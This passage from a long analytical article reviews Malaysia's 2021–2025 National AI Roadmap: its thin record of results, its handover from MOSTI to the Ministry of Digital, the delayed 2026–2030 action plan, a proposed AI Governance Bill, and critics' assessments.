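UTM's faculty opened in May 2024 and offers undergraduate, master's and doctoral degrees. It will help with the shortage of specialists, but slowly, since its first undergraduates could not finish before the roadmap expired. Such a faculty was not among the roadmap's main targets, though the roadmap may have helped UTM make the case for it. By the end of 2024, UTM had also led the drafting of the roadmap, helped write the guidelines and taken on the consortium.

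The 2025 budget assigned a speciality to each university it funded. Universiti Malaya would work on medicine, especially cancer. Universiti Putra Malaysia would set up a centre for cryptology with the national cybersecurity agency, Universiti Sains Malaysia would support the semiconductor industry, and Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia would develop machine translation for Malay. None was assigned supply chains, the roadmap's chosen speciality, which suggests that the budget was not based on the roadmap's priorities.

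MOSTI can claim more credit for the National Technology and Innovation Sandbox, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. The sandbox supported 202 projects with RM115 million from 2020 onwards, or about RM570,000 each, and nearly a fifth were in agriculture and forestry. But it is older than the roadmap and open to every kind of technology, and Mohd Sharef does not say how many projects used AI.

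### Computing power, skills and public training

The largest sums came from foreign technology companies. According to Mohd Sharef, Oracle committed more than US$6.5 billion to AI and cloud infrastructure in Malaysia, Amazon Web Services US$6.2 billion and Microsoft US$2.2 billion, while Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL Power planned a US$4.3 billion data centre in Johor. These pledges total about US$19 billion, roughly 900 times the roadmap's stated budget. She does not connect them to the roadmap, and a plan with such a small budget probably did not attract them.

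Most small firms had not adopted AI, despite the growth in data centres. In The Star's *Four years for AI excellence* (2026), Sam Majid, head of the National AI Office, which the government launched in December 2024, said that 69 per cent of small firms knew about AI but only 26 per cent had adopted it. He blamed high costs and a lack of expertise. By the roadmap's count of firms, 26 per cent is about 284,000, while its target was for 875,000 to use the cloud for AI. The two measures differ, since a firm can use AI without having set up cloud storage for it, but the shortfall is too large for this difference to explain.

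Sam also said that Malaysia had about 3,000 AI professionals and needed 30,000. No published figures show how many of the 200,000 pupils or 500,000 employees in the roadmap's talent strategy took part in any programme. Several bodies did offer training, though all of them had reasons to do so without a roadmap. They included the talent agency TalentCorp, MDEC and the National Institute of Public Administration, which ran AI courses for officials.

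MyDIGITAL, not MOSTI, produced the best-known public AI training, *AI untuk Rakyat* ("AI for the People"), which consists of two free courses, AI Aware and AI Appreciate, adapted from Intel's material and offered in four languages. A photograph in MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) shows Anwar launching it on 16 January 2024 with the economy minister, the head of the public service and an Intel executive. The government made the courses compulsory for all civil servants, which alone should have taken attendance far beyond the 8,000 people the roadmap hoped to reach with its awareness programmes. MOSTI's figure of 63 per cent either includes this training, and so credits MOSTI with another ministry's work, or omits the most visible AI training in the country. No public record shows that the roadmap's own rating for organisations, the "AI SCORE", was used.

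### The eleven use cases

The demonstration projects had most of the roadmap's published budget but are its least documented part. There is no public evidence that MOSTI completed any of the 11 by the end of 2024, or that it spent the RM50 million set aside for ten of them. In her later case study, Mohd Sharef still describes the NBAIC as using the roadmap "to identify" national use cases. She includes finance among their fields, although finance was not one of the roadmap's five areas.

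Malaysia did have working AI projects in similar fields. Cancer Research Malaysia developed MeMoSA, a mobile app that checks photographs of the mouth for early signs of cancer and could help rural patients far from a clinic. As part of a MOSTI programme, the Academy of Sciences Malaysia leads a project in the Pasoh forest reserve that uses robots, sensors and machine learning to identify and record species. Neither project matches any of the 11. Mohd Sharef's source for the cancer app also dates from 2020, before the drafters began.

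Some of the 11 may have gone ahead quietly, under other names or with other funding, but a later list makes it less likely that they were well established. Newswav's *Fifty-five use cases identified to drive AI adoption across sectors in Malaysia* reports on Gobind's answer in parliament in August 2025, again to the member for Kubang Pasu. By then, the National AI Office's work with other ministries included a platform to forecast supply and demand in farming and a system to detect pests, neither of which was on the roadmap's list of 11.

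## Replacement by a new plan and verdicts on the old one, 2024–2026

### From one ministry to another

In March 2024 MOSTI still planned to extend its AI roadmap to 2030, but by July the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, was saying that "a few ministries" were discussing whether Malaysia needed a new one. His remarks appear in *Charting a cohesive national strategy for AI* (2024), an article from The Edge Malaysia republished by MIDA, the government's investment agency.

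Fabian Bigar told The Edge that Malaysia should refresh the roadmap and create a recognised AI authority to carry out policy, rather than only "issuing guidelines and road maps". He had just become the top civil servant at the new Ministry of Digital and had previously been chief executive of MyDIGITAL Corporation, which runs the digital-economy programme.

The cabinet approved such a body, the National AI Office (NAIO), on 28 August 2024 and put it under the Ministry of Digital, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)*. By the time MOSTI published its ethics guidelines and reported that the roadmap was 63 per cent complete, the government had already chosen another ministry to host the central AI body.

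The NAIO had a weak start. Two weeks before its launch on 12 December, the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that his ministry would review the office's structure, according to Bernama's *Digital Ministry To Review Structure Of National AI Office* (2024). The office's head, Sam Majid, told journalists that it was not the gatekeeper of AI in Malaysia. SoyaCincau's *National AI Office officially opens its door* (2024) adds that MyDIGITAL Corporation would "incubate" the office for 12 months.

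The National AI Office's work nevertheless overlapped with MOSTI's from the beginning. Its *About NAIO* lists seven deliverables, including an action plan for 2026–2030, a regulatory framework and an AI code of ethics. The action plan replaced the extension Chang had announced in March, and the roadmap had already promised a code of ethics.

Neither ministry appears to have published a formal division of roles. The clearest statement of their roles came only on 29 June 2026, when Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim unveiled Malaysia Digital 2030, a plan for the whole digital economy. The plan made the Ministry of Digital the lead agency for turning Malaysia into an AI-powered nation, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia launches digital action plan to drive AI growth* (2026).

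### The roadmap's last year

MOSTI kept the roadmap, at least in name. In August 2025, four months before it expired, Chang said Malaysia would use it to become one of the world's top 20 AI economies by 2030, with AI adding more than RM60 billion to GDP, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Aims To Be In Top 20 AI Economies By 2030* (2025). He did not explain how a plan ending in 2025 would achieve a 2030 goal. He cited the roadmap again that November at a forum in Vietnam, where he said MOSTI would "continue to play a strategic role", as Bernama's *Malaysia Pushes Youth Readiness For AI Era* (2025) reports.

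In practice, MOSTI mainly supported research and new products. One of its agencies, the Malaysian Research Accelerator for Technology and Innovation, launched a programme in August 2025 to match companies' problems with AI products and help run pilot projects. The programme aimed to train 50 AI fellows and involve more than 30 corporations. It was part of the National Technology and Innovation Sandbox, which by Chang's count had brought 77 technologies of all kinds to market since 2020.

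MOSTI also kept some responsibility for computing power. The OECD's *MY-AI Portal* describes a website that MIMOS, a research agency under the ministry, runs as a step towards providing high-performance computing. The site also links to AI training and tools. It dates from 2024 and is listed as active. It partly answers the question about high-performance computing that Ku Abd Rahman Ku Ismail, the opposition member for Kubang Pasu, had put to MOSTI that October.

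By MOSTI's measure, more than a third of the roadmap was unfinished in September 2024. There seems to be no public list of the remaining measures or of who took them over. Some of the work continued under the Ministry of Digital. The OECD's *AI initiatives from Malaysia* includes a voluntary AI Code of Ethics from 2026, which helps organisations apply Malaysia's seven AI principles. It also includes MY-AI Standards, a service run by AI Malaysia, the NAIO's successor, to promote international standards. There is no sign that anyone took over the AI-Catalyst hub, the "AI SCORE" rating or the regional centre for supply chains.

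Ku Abd Rahman returned to the subject in August 2025, this time asking about the NAIO. Gobind replied with investment figures and gave no update on the roadmap. The Star's *Digital Ministry secures RM3.29bil in AI investments* (2025) reports that the NAIO attracted RM3.29 billion (about US$780 million) in approved investments in the first half of the year, which could create 6,920 jobs. Bernama's *Malaysia Records RM13.29 Bln Approved Investments In AI For January-June* gives the same number of jobs but puts the investments at RM13.29 billion. The extra digit is probably a typing error, since Newswav also reports RM3.29 billion. Newswav quotes Gobind as crediting the AI sector's investments to the Malaysia Digital initiative, so The Star may have overstated the NAIO's role.

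MOSTI does not appear to have published a completion figure for the end of 2025, so the last known figure is 63 per cent, from September 2024. No official evaluation or audit of the roadmap seems to be public either. The entry *National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap (AI‑Rmap)* in the OECD database gives no results, although it dates from almost four months after the roadmap expired.

### The wait for a successor

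Gobind first expected to launch the new plan by the third quarter of 2025, with a chapter on AI education, according to The Star's *AI roadmap by 3Q this year*. On 23 June the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, said it was in its final stages, as The Vibes' *Malaysia finalises National AI Technology Action Plan to align ethics and innovation* (2025) reports. Gobind told parliament much the same on 20 August, according to Malay Mail, though nine days earlier he had said the NAIO was still drafting it.

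In October he moved the date to December, as reported in *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December* (Mohd Shaharuddin, 2025). The National AI Office then asked the public to comment on a draft by 30 November, which left the office a month at most to consider the replies. The draft, *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, lists final approval among the remaining steps.

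The December date passed as well. In February 2026 Anwar urged ministries to carry out agreed decisions on digital and AI policy faster, according to Bernama's *PM Anwar Urges Faster Implementation Of National Digital, AI Agenda* (2026). He launched the AI plan on 28 July 2026, together with AI Malaysia Berhad, the permanent corporation that replaced the NAIO. The NAIO's incubation was planned to last 12 months but took more than 19. The government does not appear to have announced when the plan was approved.

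Malaysia therefore had no current national AI plan for almost seven months. The gap probably did little harm, because the NAIO kept working and the ethics guidelines were still available. The government had also allocated RM1.36 billion to the Ministry of Digital in the 2026 budget, as Bernama reported. MOSTI had been much later with the original roadmap, launching it 19 months into its five-year term.

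### What the new plan changed

In its draft, the NAIO neither named the 2021–2025 roadmap nor assessed its results. It wrote only that "without an updated roadmap" Malaysia risked losing talent and a share of foreign investment in AI. The OECD's summary of the final plan describes a move "from building readiness to delivering results", which suggests that the first stage was complete, but the last official figure for the roadmap does not support that.

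The table compares the two plans, using the AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026* fact sheet for the new targets.

| | Roadmap, 2021–2025 | Action plan, 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry | MOSTI | Ministry of Digital |
| Central body | AI-CIU, a proposed unit under the science minister | AI Malaysia Berhad, a permanent corporation |
| Measures | 22 initiatives under six strategies | 28 initiatives: 14 for particular sectors and 14 for shared needs such as talent and data |
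| Economic growth | 30 per cent increase in the growth rate | 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year |
| Work and skills | 500,000 employees registered for retraining | 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs |
| International ranking | Top 40 for open government data | Top 20 for AI readiness by 2028 and top 10 by 2030 |
| Safety | An AI risk management system | Malaysia AI Safety Institute (MY-AISafe) |

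The upper end of the new growth target, 1.2 percentage points, equals the gap in the 2018 simulation behind the roadmap's 30 per cent figure, so the target has changed less than the figures suggest. Percentage points are harder to misread, and the fact sheet also gives the gain as roughly RM13 billion to RM20 billion a year. However, AI's share of growth will be as hard to measure as before.

The ranking target is easier to check. According to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025), Malaysia was 24th in the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, one place below the ranking MOSTI had cited as evidence of progress. If the new target refers to the same index, Malaysia must climb 14 places by 2030.

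AI Malaysia has a mandate to coordinate the new plan across ministries and industries, according to its *About NAIO*, whereas the AI-CIU, the central body in the roadmap, was never more than a proposal. Being a corporation may help AI Malaysia survive a change of minister, but does not by itself give it power over other ministries. Its safety institute will help regulators and organisations assess AI risks. This is a more definite version of the roadmap's risk system, which had no stated users.

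The larger change is in the law. The roadmap planned a review of existing laws and a code of ethics, while the NAIO's draft envisaged an AI Governance Act. The NAIO opened a public consultation on the bill on 10 July 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026). Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* describes a Central AI Authority that would assess risks, collect incident reports, investigate and order corrections. The government aimed to complete the bill by the end of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*.

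The new plan still includes demonstration projects, but fewer than the roadmap did. The draft had six "catalytic initiatives", which the NAIO expected to show results within 18 months. Three applied AI to medical diagnosis, city management and online public services. The other three were a search for foreign and Malaysian talent, special zones for AI, and the governance framework. Healthcare and public services were also among the roadmap's fields. The fact sheet's incomplete list of sectors does not include supply chains, which the roadmap had chosen as its speciality.

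At the launch, Gobind contrasted the new plan's "whole-of-nation approach" with a "whole-of-government" one. The whole-of-nation approach differed little from the roadmap's "quadruple helix", a term the NAIO's draft still used.

### How outsiders judged the roadmap

In the most favourable outside account, a 2025 case study for the International Science Council, Mohd Sharef concluded that Malaysia had "laid a robust foundation" for innovation, talent and responsible governance. She was not entirely an outsider, because she chairs the young scientists' network at the Academy of Sciences Malaysia, whose framework influenced the roadmap.

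Her evidence is mostly policies, budgets and companies' investment pledges, and she does not compare results with the roadmap's targets. Nor did all the progress she cites come from the roadmap. Her example of data sharing between agencies, the Government Central Data Exchange, is a project of the Ministry of Digital. She attributes university teachers' growing enthusiasm for AI largely to its worldwide influence, which could also explain much of the other progress. But "foundation" is a modest claim, and the ethics guidelines and the work on standards partly support it.

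Fabian told The Edge that the roadmap had become outdated because it "unfortunately" came out before ChatGPT, and AI had advanced a great deal since. He was right about the dates, but he also worked for the ministry that stood to gain from a new plan. MOSTI could have revised the old one, which its drafters had called a "living document", but it doesn't seem to have published a new edition. ChatGPT's release also doesn't explain the roadmap's main failures, because the AI-CIU, the consortia and the timetable for sharing data did not depend on which kind of AI was popular.

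Poor coordination was a more serious criticism. The Edge described Malaysia's efforts as "fragmented and uncoordinated", and Jun-E Tan, a researcher at the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, said the priority was to keep the many existing projects from working in isolation. She wanted better links between ministries, and between AI specialists and experts in the fields where AI was used.

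Laurence Liew of AI Singapore, that country's national AI programme, doubted that a central body was the answer. He argued that agencies know their own fields best, so a government should give them a common vision and let them decide how to pursue it. Chang replied that Malaysia needed a "cross-ministry committee". This was surprising, because his ministry had set up the NBAIC to coordinate the roadmap about a year and a half earlier. Either the NBAIC did not bring the right ministries together or it lacked the authority to direct them. Liew's approach had in effect been tried too, since the roadmap provided a common vision, but agencies still planned their AI work separately.

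In June 2026, Gobind said that making the NAIO permanent would give it authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs, according to Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026). This implies that the office had lacked such authority for its first year and a half.

People in industry wanted a narrower focus. Prashant Kumar of the consulting firm Accenture Song argued that Malaysia could not compete across the whole of AI and should choose a few areas to excel in. David Lim, the founder of the Malaysian company Wise AI, recommended niches with quick returns. The roadmap had already chosen supply chains as a niche, but The Edge's long article does not mention this. Chang, the minister in charge, named medicine, agriculture and education as areas where Malaysia could benefit from existing technology. He apparently no longer mentioned supply chains, so the roadmap's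 choice had probably had little influence on policy.

Liew also said that a small country's strategy must include investment plans, because such a country cannot afford large-scale experiments. The roadmap did badly on this point, stating no budget for four of its six strategies. Chang said that a shortage of money made it hardly feasible for Malaysia to develop new AI models. The Ministry of Digital's budget for 2026 alone was about 16 times the RM85.4 million stated in the roadmap, though it covered all of the ministry's work.

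Civil-society groups objected to the lack of enforceable rules. Sinar Project, a Malaysian group that campaigns for open government, wrote in *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025) that the national framework offered "broad ethical principles" but urgently needed "operational assurances". It also called for access to information to be a core principle of AI governance. The roadmap's record supports that demand, since MOSTI did not publish the action plans behind its 63 per cent figure or, apparently, the names of the members of the committee that oversaw them.

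Chang defended a lighter approach in 2024, saying overly rigid regulation could stifle innovation. Access Partnership, a technology policy consultancy, raised a similar concern about the 2026 bill. It expected the bill to bring "potentially onerous" compliance work and thought it might cover foreign AI companies and data centres. But the government accepted, by proposing the bill, that voluntary guidelines were not enough. It gave the public three weeks to comment, until 31 July.
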